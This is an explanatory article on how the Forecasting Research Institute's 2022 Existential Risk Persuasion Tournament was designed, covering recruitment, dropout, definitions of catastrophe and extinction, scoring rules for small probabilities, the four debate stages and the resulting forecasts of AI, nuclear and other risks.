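# How the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament Was Designed

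## Why the tournament was held and who took part

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and use forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants estimated how likely artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other dangers were to kill a large part of humanity, or nearly all of it, by dates as late as 2100. Roughly half were superforecasters, generalists who had been unusually accurate on short-run questions. The rest were experts on one of the dangers or on existential risk as a whole, which is the risk of human extinction or equally permanent ruin. Participants first forecast alone, then argued in teams and revised their numbers.

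### Forecasts that nobody can score

In an ordinary forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities on the same questions, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues developed the method in contests that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, held between 2011 and 2015. Typical questions were who would win a foreign election, what the price of gold would be or whether protests would break out in a given country, and the answers came within a year or two. Tetlock's team found that it could beat a simple average of everyone's forecasts by training people, putting them in teams, weighting their answers and picking out the best forecasters, who became known as superforecasters.

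Part of the 30% advantage that superforecasters are often said to have over professional intelligence analysts came from the method used to combine forecasts. The review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* traces the figure to a comparison between the analysts and the project's best such method. The same review found surprisingly few studies that compare generalists with experts.

These contests use a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting the probability she really believes. A standard example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a candidate a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the candidate wins and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if the candidate loses. If she really believes 70%, her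 expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reported 90% instead, she would score 0.01 after a win and 0.81 after a loss, for an expected score of 0.25. If she reported 50%, she would score 0.25 either way. In general, a forecaster who believes *q* and reports *p* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is lowest when she reports what she believes.

None of this helps much with forecasting extinction, because the answer for 2100 will come too late for forecasters to learn from it, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Financial rewards do not solve the problem either. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, was one of the tournament's organisers. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024),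 he said that it is hard to make people care about a $10 reward for accuracy about 2100.

Low-probability forecasts are also hard to compare, even after the outcome is known. If one person says 1% and another says 0.1%, and the world survives, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001. The difference is tiny, although the first forecast implies ten times the expected loss of life. A single survival also provides very little evidence about which forecast was more accurate. Researchers would need many comparable events to tell, and they have none for extinction.

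### The 2021 grant application and the 2022 plan

Before the tournament, the most cited estimates of existential risk came from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Estimates varied between authors. For biological risk alone, Williams, who wrote up the tournament's biological questions with FRI, lists earlier figures from 0.01% to 3.3%. Part of this spread may come from differing definitions, since the figures refer to different outcomes, among them human extinction, a population decline of more than 95% and Ord's broader "existential catastrophe".

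Karger and Tetlock applied for a grant in the summer of 2021. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the COVID-19 pandemic had made such risks vivid, that some people were claiming to have foreseen it, and that he and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of a large group's views on long-run dangers. They wanted experts and accurate forecasters to answer the same carefully defined questions, so that different forecasts would reflect different beliefs about the world rather than different readings of the questions.

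Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock set out the plan in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in March 2022. They started from a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that resolve soon can be scored strictly but may have little to do with extinction, while the questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve. They proposed using both kinds. Short-run questions would serve as early-warning indicators. On long-run questions, forecasters would also predict the forecasts of other skilled people, a method called reciprocal scoring that gives feedback in days.

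The report covers ten such challenges, several of which concern the forecasters more than the questions. The authors did not know whether generalists or specialists would do better, so they proposed mixing them. They worried that scoring rules might not reward fine distinctions among very small probabilities. They also thought it risky to have even experienced professionals work on existential risk without preparation, and suggested exercises in simulated worlds for practicing with probabilities below 1%.

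Karger and colleagues also addressed the objection that long-range forecasting is a waste of effort because accuracy falls to the level of chance a few years out. They replied that the most useful participants would probably be people who update quickly over short ranges, and that even gains limited to the next one to five years could save a great many lives. This is a reasonable defence of the short-run questions, but it gives much less support to estimating the probability of extinction by 2100.

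Members of Founders Pledge, an organisation of entrepreneurs who commit part of their wealth to charity, paid for the planning work. A grant covered the tournament itself, including bonus money that the organisers set aside for forecasts that would resolve years later. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on existential risk, had not funded the tournament when recruitment opened, though it later paid for a follow-up project on AI.

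### Recruitment

In the spring of 2022, the organisers advertised for experts on blogs, Twitter and the Effective Altruism Forum, using the tournament's working title, "Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament". They also wrote to organisations working on existential risk, academic departments, and university and company laboratories. Applicants had to have studied existential risk, formally or informally, and the call encouraged people who doubted their qualifications to apply anyway. Participants had to commit to at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks, a minimum of 36 hours, and their pay depended on engagement and accuracy.

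The call also promised a training module called CHAMPS KNOW, which had improved forecasting accuracy in a randomised trial. This was less than the planning report had proposed, because general forecasting training is not the same as practice with tiny probabilities. Karger conceded to Rodriguez and Harris that the tournament "went with the standard approach" to eliciting low probabilities and largely did not address the question of how best to do it.

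About 500 people applied. Two analysts, working independently, sorted them by publication record and work history; where they disagreed, a third rater settled the matter after a group discussion. The organisers wanted the number of experts in each field to follow roughly the number of questions about it, which is why AI dominates. According to FRI's 2023 working paper on the tournament, the experts comprised:

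| Field | Experts |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 32 |
| Existential risk in general | 15 |
| Biological risk | 12 |
| Nuclear risk | 12 |
| Climate | 9 |
| Total | 80 |

The experts ranged from well-published AI researchers at leading laboratories to graduate students. Williams counts 14 biorisk experts, of whom eight were graduate students and one was a professor, although the working paper gives the total as 12. In a survey, 44% of the experts said they had spent more than 200 hours (about five weeks of full-time work) working directly on existential risk in the previous year, compared with 11% of superforecasters.

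The superforecasters came through Good Judgment Inc., the company that continues Tetlock's earlier forecasting project. According to Williams, they qualified either by being identified as superforecasters in a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues or by finishing near the top of a later short-run tournament run by the company. In online comments afterwards, some participants doubted that the organisers had applied the label strictly, mostly because they had seen weak arguments in their own teams. Even so, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, an analysis of the first 38 questions to resolve, a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

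The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, as Williams reports. The experts in the working paper add up to 80, and 89 superforecasters completed the survey at the start of the tournament. FRI's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reverses the two figures.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) usually reports a group's view as its median, the middle forecast when all are ranked by size. If five people say 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 40%, the median is 1%, whereas the mean is almost 9%, nearly all of it due to one person's forecast. On the 38 resolved questions, FRI found that taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance. But medians are less reliable for small groups. Among nine climate experts, for example, the median is just the fifth-ranked person's forecast.

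### Who stayed, and who came in the first place

The tournament is best known for comparing the forecasts of experts and superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Whether that gap reflects knowledge of the subject depends on who was in each group and who stayed until the end.

A reader commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post introducing the working paper, cited dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If those rates apply to the full groups, about 17 superforecasters and 41 experts left. Participants who replied to the same post described the work as slow and draining. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, often waited more than a week for feedback, and never felt connected to a team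 of mostly anonymous usernames.

Uneven dropout can distort the results even if no one changes their mind. If experts who expect disaster find the exercise more worthwhile and stay while less worried experts drop out, the expert median rises between the first stage and the last, and the gap with the superforecasters widens. If the worried experts are busier and leave first, the median falls and the gap narrows.

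Karger accepted part of this. He told Rodriguez and Harris that attrition was "a big problem" for measuring how far beliefs moved during the tournament. He was less troubled about the final levels, because those who stayed hardly changed their forecasts and he thought those who left would not have changed theirs much either. That argument works only if those who left had started with similar forecasts to those who stayed. The surveys on biological risk allow a partial check. Seventy-three of the 89 superforecasters and seven of the 14 biorisk experts completed the closing survey, and Williams reports that the main patterns in the two surveys also hold among people who answered both. This is somewhat reassuring, but seven people is a very small group. FRI learned from the attrition and, for its next study, on nuclear risk, chose to survey about 100 experts instead of keeping them on an online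 platform for four months.

The other worry is that many more of the experts than the superforecasters had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists regard existential risk as one of the most important problems in the world. If they arrived with higher estimates of that risk, comparing experts with superforecasters partly means comparing effective altruists with everyone else. Attending a meetup is a loose measure of belonging to the movement, but a difference of 33 percentage points is hard to dismiss.

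The reader who cited the dropout rates suspected a subtler bias. Joining a long tournament is normal for a superforecaster but odd for a working scientist, so the scientists who agree may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including arguments that the world could end this century. The reader suggested recruiting academics from unrelated fields as a comparison group, since they would have to give up a similar amount of time.

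Selection could also have narrowed the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend some 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters turned him down because they thought the risks were not real and expected to find the questions dull. Karger did not think the absence of worried experts had a large effect, because the experts' estimates resemble those in earlier studies. That similarity is weaker evidence if the earlier studies drew on the same circles, and Ord, whose estimates were the standard reference, is a founder of the effective altruism movement.

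FRI does not claim that its experts represent their fields. When a reader asked about the biorisk group, the organisers answered that several of their recruitment channels had close ties to effective altruism, and that they would expect their biorisk experts to be more worried about catastrophe than people at a global health security conference. They then added a warning to Williams's post that the group was not a representative sample. Karger called the experts "a convenience sample" and said he would rather have started from a defined population, as the research group AI Impacts does when it surveys published computer scientists about AI. That method at least lets researchers see who declined to answer, though response rates can still be low. Only 17% of the researchers whom AI Impacts approached in 2022 responded.

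## The questions and their time horizons

For the core questions, all participants, whatever their field, estimated how likely AI, nuclear weapons and other causes were to lead to a catastrophe or human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also received a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions and could answer more, and some answered all 45, as Karger said in the podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris.

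"Shorter-run" is a loose label for questions with very different time horizons. One question was how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024, for which the median superforecaster said $35 million and the median expert $65 million. Another was when AI would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers, for which the median superforecaster said 2050 and the median expert 2038. Others dealt with democracy, clean energy and disease outbreaks. Because there were so many topics, too few people gave both an early and a late forecast on the shorter-run questions for FRI to measure how opinions had changed. Karger called this a flaw of the project.

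Matt Clancy, who used the tournament's forecasts in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), reports 59 questions, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports 172. The larger figure probably counts each date separately, since each date needs its own forecast and score. Three dates for each of 59 questions would make 177, which is close to 172. Subtracting the 45 shorter-run questions from 59 leaves 14.

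### What counts as catastrophe and extinction

The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or more than about 800 million people at the 2022 population. It defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, so an event could count as extinction even if some people survived.

The extinction threshold is stricter than it may sound. A disaster that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave 800,000 people alive, 160 times the limit of 5,000. Forecasters who took extinction to mean that nearly everyone dies may have overestimated its probability. The definition also excludes some outcomes that Ord would include. He counts any destruction of humanity's long-term potential as an existential catastrophe, so a permanent worldwide tyranny could qualify even if nobody died.

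In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said the organisers spent about six months on definitions. In earlier writing on AI risk, he had found definitions ranging from AI annoying people to AI killing everyone, which made the probabilities impossible to compare. The tournament took three pages to describe an AI-caused existential catastrophe. Even the bestseller question needed rules requiring the AI to do most of the writing, with minimal human input, and allowing a panel to decide doubtful cases.

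The organisers kept questions about catastrophic pandemics out of the main tournament and asked them in a survey afterwards. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with FRI, explains that the funders were worried about information hazards, meaning knowledge that could help someone do harm. The median superforecaster gave engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and natural ones 1%. Participants never had to defend these forecasts to a team, so they are less comparable with the others than they appear in a single table of risks.

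The organisers also asked about total risk directly, which allows a rough check against the sum of the separate causes. For catastrophe by 2100, the superforecasters' medians were 4% for nuclear weapons, 2.13% for AI, 1.8% for pathogens and 0.05% for natural events such as asteroid impacts. These add up to about 8%, close to their median of 9% for all causes. The fit is much worse for extinction, where the probabilities are smaller. The medians for the same four causes add up to 0.47%, but the median for all causes was 1%. Medians need not add up exactly, and participants may have had other dangers in mind.

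### Why the dates run from 2024 to 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute intends to compare accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050. If the people who did best on the 2024 questions also do best in 2030 and 2050, that is a reason to give their forecasts for 2100 more weight. A good short-run record is little help in judging those forecasts if it no longer predicts accuracy by 2030. The organisers promised to pay prizes for accuracy on the 2024 and 2030 questions after those dates. For later dates, they rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts.

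In their planning report, Karger and colleagues expected forecasting accuracy to fall as the time horizon lengthened but to remain above chance as far out as 2040. They acknowledged that nobody knew how fast accuracy would fall.

A good set of early-warning indicators, in their view, would correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with one another, so that each added something new. To judge a candidate event *A* as a guide to a later outcome *X*, they proposed an "evidence ratio":

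|mean P(*X* given *A*) − mean P(*X* given not *A*)| ÷ (*ε* + average spread of the forecasts)

The numerator is how much the average forecast of *X* depends on whether *A* happens. The denominator is mostly how much forecasters still disagree once they assume an answer about *A*, measured by the standard deviation. The term *ε* is a small constant. Suppose forecasters give *X* an average chance of 15% if *A* happens and 5% if it does not, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in each case. The ratio is then about 2. The ratio is close to zero for an irrelevant event, such as a baseball team winning the World Series.

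The main tournament had no conditional questions of this kind about extinction from AI. FRI added a few to the closing survey, and Hadshar reports the results. Among the superforecasters who replied, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%. When they assumed that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or to have a comparable effect on the world, would arrive by 2070, their median for human extinction by 2100 was 1%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The survey did not define extinction as carefully as the tournament had, so the increases are approximate.

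Even an informative event cannot settle a dispute if both sides give it the same probability. Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found that their median short-run forecasts differed little. In the 2024 episode by Rodriguez and Harris, he called it "completely wishful thinking" to expect two years of answers to show who was right about the risk.

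### Reading the AI forecasts across dates

Anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050 and by 2100, so a consistent forecaster's numbers can only rise or stay level. Hadshar gives these medians for AI, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
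| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The periods between the dates have different lengths, so it helps to turn the figures into yearly risks. If *P*₁ is the probability by the earlier date, *P*₂ the probability by the later one and *n* the number of years between them, the constant yearly risk *h* that connects them is

*h* = 1 − [(1 − *P*₂) ÷ (1 − *P*₁)]^(1/*n*)

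The AI experts' forecasts imply an annual risk of 1 − (0.95 ÷ 0.9965)^(1/20), or about 0.24%, between 2030 and 2050. The table below gives the results for catastrophe, counting eight years from the tournament to the end of 2030. The last column uses the superforecasters' medians for nuclear catastrophe, which were 0.5%, 1.83% and 4%.

| Period | AI, superforecasters | AI, experts | Nuclear, superforecasters |
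|---|---|---|---|
| To 2030 | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| 2030–2050 | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.07% |
| 2050–2100 | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.04% |

The nuclear risk is fairly steady, as one might expect since the weapons already exist. Superforecasters put the yearly AI risk about 30 times higher after 2030 than before, and experts put it about five times higher. The two groups differ most about the near future, with the experts' yearly AI risk about 35 times the superforecasters' until 2030 and only about five times after 2050.

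These yearly figures are only rough, because the person with the median forecast for one date may not have the median forecast for another. Suppose three people give 0%, 1% and 4% for 2050 and, in the same order, 9%, 2% and 5% for 2100. The median rises by four percentage points, from 1% to 5%, but the individual increases are nine points, one point and one point, so the median increase is only one point. The apparent fall in yearly AI risk after 2050 could arise in this way. That fall is somewhat at odds with the superforecasters' median date for the arrival of advanced AI, which was 2060.

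### Why very small probabilities are a problem

According to Karger, most forecasting research concerns events whose true probability is between 20% and 80%. Nearly all the XPT's core forecasts are far below that range, where the choice of scoring rule matters much more.

The Brier score depends on the absolute distance between two probabilities. The main alternative, the logarithmic score, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is also a proper scoring rule, and lower is again better. The two rules treat forecasts of 1% and 0.1% very differently:

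| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, event happens | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.0101 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.0010 |

If the event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% receive almost the same Brier score, but their logarithmic scores differ by 2.3. The choice of rule therefore affects how much reason a forecaster has to think carefully about small probabilities. Someone who believes 1% but reports 0.1% worsens her expected Brier score by 0.000081, the same amount as if she believed 50% and reported 50.9%. Under the logarithmic rule, the first error worsens her expected score almost 90 times as much as the second. The drawback of the logarithmic rule is that a forecast of exactly zero receives an infinite penalty if the event occurs, so one careless answer can outweigh all of a person's other scores.

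Neither rule can make up for a lack of events. Each time a feared event fails to happen, the evidence shifts towards a forecast of 0.1% over one of 1% by a factor of 0.999 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.009. It would take about 330 independent cases without an event to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1.

People may also lack stable estimates of small probabilities. FRI surveyed several hundred members of the public through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. Both were between the superforecasters' and the experts' answers. FRI then showed the same people eight to ten unlikely events with known probabilities and asked for odds in the form "1 in so many" instead of percentages. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused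 by AI, drops by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

Because FRI introduced odds and a list of rare events together, the survey does not isolate the effect of odds. When FRI later removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger thought they might be very poor at judging small probabilities, or might only have meant that the risk was as low as possible. In comments on FRI's announcement, readers disagreed about which change mattered more. One proposed separating the two effects by comparing a list of rare events in percentages with a list of common events in odds.

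Examples can also push estimates up and closer to the truth. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the chance of death by lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the figure of about 1 in 50,000 that Karger gave. This is only one person's answer to one question.

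It is unclear how far the problem extends to the tournament's participants, because FRI had not repeated the experiment with them when Karger gave the interview. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect, since most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous, because a drop of even three orders of magnitude would transform the estimates. There is some evidence that participants could use very small numbers and agree on them, since both groups put the risk of extinction from natural causes at about 0.004%. However, the record of asteroid impacts gave them a starting point for that estimate, and there is no such record for AI.

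### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the first test of the tournament's short-term forecasts. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The public was less accurate by 1.82 standard deviations, which put its typical member around the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

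The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. The median of their forecasts probably did slightly better than assuming no change, but not better than extending the trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, and simple algorithms tend to do well on such questions. The results on the 38 questions are therefore weak evidence of who would notice a sudden break from the past, such as most of the catastrophes in the core questions.

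AI progress did break from expectations, and both groups underestimated it. These are the average probabilities that each group gave to the results that AI systems achieved:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

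On clean energy, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The two groups tied overall, but their accuracy differed by subject, and on AI the experts' forecasts were clearly closer to what happened.

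FRI's data do not show that the experts are more likely to be right about the danger from AI. Across participants, the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold a distinctive view of the risks by 2100. Nobody can yet measure whether short-run accuracy goes with long-run accuracy, but even if it does, the first 38 answers give no reason to trust the worried participants more than the unworried, or the reverse.

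The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Other questions cover global temperature, employment in rich countries and public health emergencies. Together they will allow the first comparison of the same people's accuracy over two years and over eight. The 2030 questions about catastrophe will probably provide almost no evidence about which group was more accurate. If AI causes no catastrophe by then, that outcome will favor the superforecasters' forecast of 0.01% over the experts' 0.35% by a factor of only 1.003.

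## The four stages and the rewards for persuasion

Participants could forecast the same question up to four times between mid-June 2022 and 31 October, when the tournament closed. They forecast first alone, then in a team of only experts or only superforecasters, then in a team that mixed the two, and finally after reading other teams' work. At each stage they gave a numerical forecast and a written rationale. The rationales and discussions ran to more than five million words, or about 30,000 per participant.

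### The stages in order

In the first stage, participants could not see one another's forecasts. If a team talks before its members write down their forecasts, a confident speaker can pull everyone towards one number, and researchers cannot recover what the others would have said. In their planning report, Karger and colleagues had favoured having team members forecast privately before debating, following the Delphi method of polling experts in rounds. Participants were still exposed to some outside opinions at this stage. One reader of the working paper noticed that the background material for the AI questions listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were 5%.

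Suppose an AI expert starts by forecasting a 6% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, which was the AI experts' median at this stage. Her forecasts for the second and third stages are invented to illustrate the process.

In the second stage, the organisers put superforecasters and experts in separate teams. The expert teams mixed fields, so an AI researcher might argue with specialists in nuclear weapons or climate. Team members read one another's rationales, commented on an online platform and revised their forecasts, all before any contact between superforecasters and experts. In the example, a nuclear specialist points out that millions of people live in very remote places and would be hard to kill, and the AI expert lowers her forecast to 5%.

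In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with a team of experts (Clancy 2024, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*). People kept their old teammates and saw the other side's arguments for the first time. A superforecaster tells the AI expert that people have overhyped AI for decades, and she lowers her forecast to 3.5%.

In the fourth stage, participants saw other teams' forecasts and discussions and revised their own forecasts once more. This gave some protection against the effects of who happened to be on a team. For example, a team with one very forceful member could now see the views of people he had not influenced. The expert sees that most other teams' forecasts are lower than her team's and settles on 3%, the AI experts' actual final median.

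One superforecaster recalled that the persuasion phases lasted nearly three months and thought little was gained after the first couple of weeks. Another participant thought the best discussions came in the later stages. A participant who replied to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement recalled having about a dozen teammates and would have preferred three to five. A member of another team said only about a third of its members joined the discussion.

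### What the money rewarded

The open call offered participants $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Karger thought the tournament required about 50 hours, which works out to between $40 and $200 an hour. The organisers paid participants for accuracy, for predicting other people's forecasts, and for persuasion. To reward persuasion, they had teammates vote on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and gave the winners cash prizes, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris.

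The planning report had proposed a stricter test. Teams would put forward explanations intended to change another team's forecasts, and an explanation would score well only if its readers became more accurate. For each reader, the score is

(*p* − *y*)² − (*p* + *d* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the reader's forecast before reading the explanation, and *d* is the change in that forecast afterwards. The outcome *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The first term is the reader's Brier score before reading, and the second is the score after. The rule averages the difference over all readers.

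Suppose a reader lowers their forecast from 30% to 15%, so *p* is 0.30 and *d* is −0.15. If the event does not happen, the reward for the explanation is 0.30² − 0.15² = 0.0675. If the event happens, the result is 0.70² − 0.85² = −0.2325, a penalty more than three times as large.

This gives writers a reason to be honest about how far readers should move. If the true probability is *q*, the expected score for moving a reader from 30% to 15% is 0.0675 − 0.30*q*, which is positive only when *q* is below 22.5%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. A writer who believes the probability is 25% would therefore expect a negative score for persuading the reader to move to 15%, even though she agrees that 30% is too high. She maximizes her expected score by persuading the reader to move to exactly 25%.

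Karger and colleagues wanted the rewards to go to "educators, not demagogues". They worried, for example, that a team might exaggerate how fast extreme weather will worsen to build support for a carbon tax. Under their rule, the team would lose points for this once the readers' forecasts turned out too high.

The rule has two weaknesses for a tournament about extinction. First, like the Brier score it is based on, it gives almost no reward for changes among very small probabilities. If the event does not happen, an explanation that moves a reader from 1% to 0.1% earns 0.000099, while one that moves a reader from 30% to 15% earns nearly 700 times as much. The planning report also allowed logarithmic scores, which would cut that factor to about 21. Second, the rule can't be applied until the outcome is known, and the outcomes for 2100 aren't known yet.

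In the XPT, teammates' votes replaced *y*. This let the organisers reward arguments about 2100 without waiting for the outcome, but it removed the check on accuracy, so an eloquent rationale that moved a whole team in the wrong direction could still win a prize. Voters may also find an argument more useful when they already agree with it, which would matter most in the single-kind teams. One advantage of votes over the formula is that teammates can reward a rationale that gives good reasons to leave a correct forecast alone. Under the formula, that rationale scores nothing because *d* = 0.

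FRI could still apply the formula to the 38 questions that have resolved, but only where it knows what readers believed before and after they saw a rationale.

### How far the forecasts moved

Before the tournament, FRI expected that argument would bring people's probabilities together, according to Morris, who wrote up the institute's plans for further research. On the questions where people had disagreed most, it mostly did not. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion was "largely a wash". Extinction from AI by 2100 was one of the few questions on which the medians came noticeably closer:

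| | First stage | End of tournament |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.62 |
| Experts' median ÷ superforecasters' median | 12 | 7.9 |

The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still almost eight times the superforecasters'. All of the narrowing came from the experts lowering their median. The superforecasters also lowered theirs slightly, which by itself would have widened the gap.

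Karger noted that the change is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if the forecasts are independent. Teammates' forecasts are unlikely to be independent after months of discussion, so the evidence is weaker than the test implies. He also found some convergence on the risk of extinction from AI by 2050 and on total extinction risk, but did not want to put much weight on any of these results.

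It is also unclear whether debate caused the change. Karger suggested that news during those months may have reassured the experts by showing that more people were paying attention to AI safety. Some experts might have lowered their forecasts just because they spent longer thinking about the question. The experts' median may also have shifted because some of them dropped out.

To separate these causes, the organisers would have needed a randomly chosen control group that revised its forecasts on the same dates without talking to anyone. If the experts in that group had gone from 6% to 4% on their own, debate would account for only one of the three percentage points. Isolating the effect of a particular stage would be even harder, because everyone went through the stages in the same order. An expert who lowered her forecast in the mixed team might have been responding late to something she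 had read in the second stage. Another group that stayed in teams of only experts or only superforecasters while the others mixed would have helped to show what the superforecasters' arguments added.

On the shorter-run questions, too few people gave both early and late forecasts for FRI to measure convergence. If each person began with 15 of the 45 questions and added others later, about 11 of the 32 AI experts would have an early forecast on any given question. If half of those 11 left, five or six would remain at the end. New forecasters joining a question could also easily change its median.

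### Why so few minds changed

Several participants blamed the platform. One told the Forecasting Research Institute that they could not remember ever changing their mind in a comment thread and had wanted to set up calls throughout the tournament. Another said they had usually forgotten the details of a question by the time feedback arrived, and found most people's notes hastily written and tiring to read.

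The number of questions made this worse. Fifty hours spread evenly over 59 questions leaves about 51 minutes per question for research, writing and debate. The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions but encouraged them to look at more. Karger now thinks he should have asked fewer questions.

The quality of argument also varied. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, told Rodriguez and Harris about an expert who cited Toby Ord's estimates and a superforecaster who replied that these were one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Neither made any progress. Discussions went better when someone pointed out a specific fact that the other person had overlooked. One superforecaster persuaded a sceptic that AI might learn to understand causality by pointing him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Even then, the sceptic probably had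 other doubts that they never discussed.

Poor engagement is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that few of even the most active participants changed their minds. The platform may still have contributed, since an active participant also needs an opponent who replies.

Another participant suspected that strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. The order of the stages could have encouraged this, since people spent the second stage building a case with others like themselves before they met anyone from the other side. But at least one participant never felt part of a team. A tournament that put some people in mixed teams from the start could test whether the order matters.

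Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when feedback is unlikely to embarrass them. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones. The same people also overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts. The 2022 planning report cites Tetlock's earlier research for a similar claim, that forecasters make bolder, more theory-driven predictions when feedback is slow.

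The evidence fits this account, but it also fits others. Someone who believes that AI will progress at an ordinary pace until 2024 but become very dangerous by 2070 would make extreme forecasts only for the long run. People who overestimate others' worry may know a lot of worried people. The pattern among strong believers also does little to explain why the superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts.

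### A smaller and more intensive debate

FRI tested the poor-engagement explanation more directly in spring 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 11 people sceptical of the danger from AI and 11 concerned about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had given low forecasts in the XPT. Staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community recommended the concerned participants, partly in response to complaints that the XPT's experts had not made the best case for worry.

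The group spent eight weeks on this one subject, with background reading, online discussion and video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' fell from 25% to 20%. The definition of existential catastrophe covered both extinction and a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years, so these figures are not directly comparable with the XPT's.

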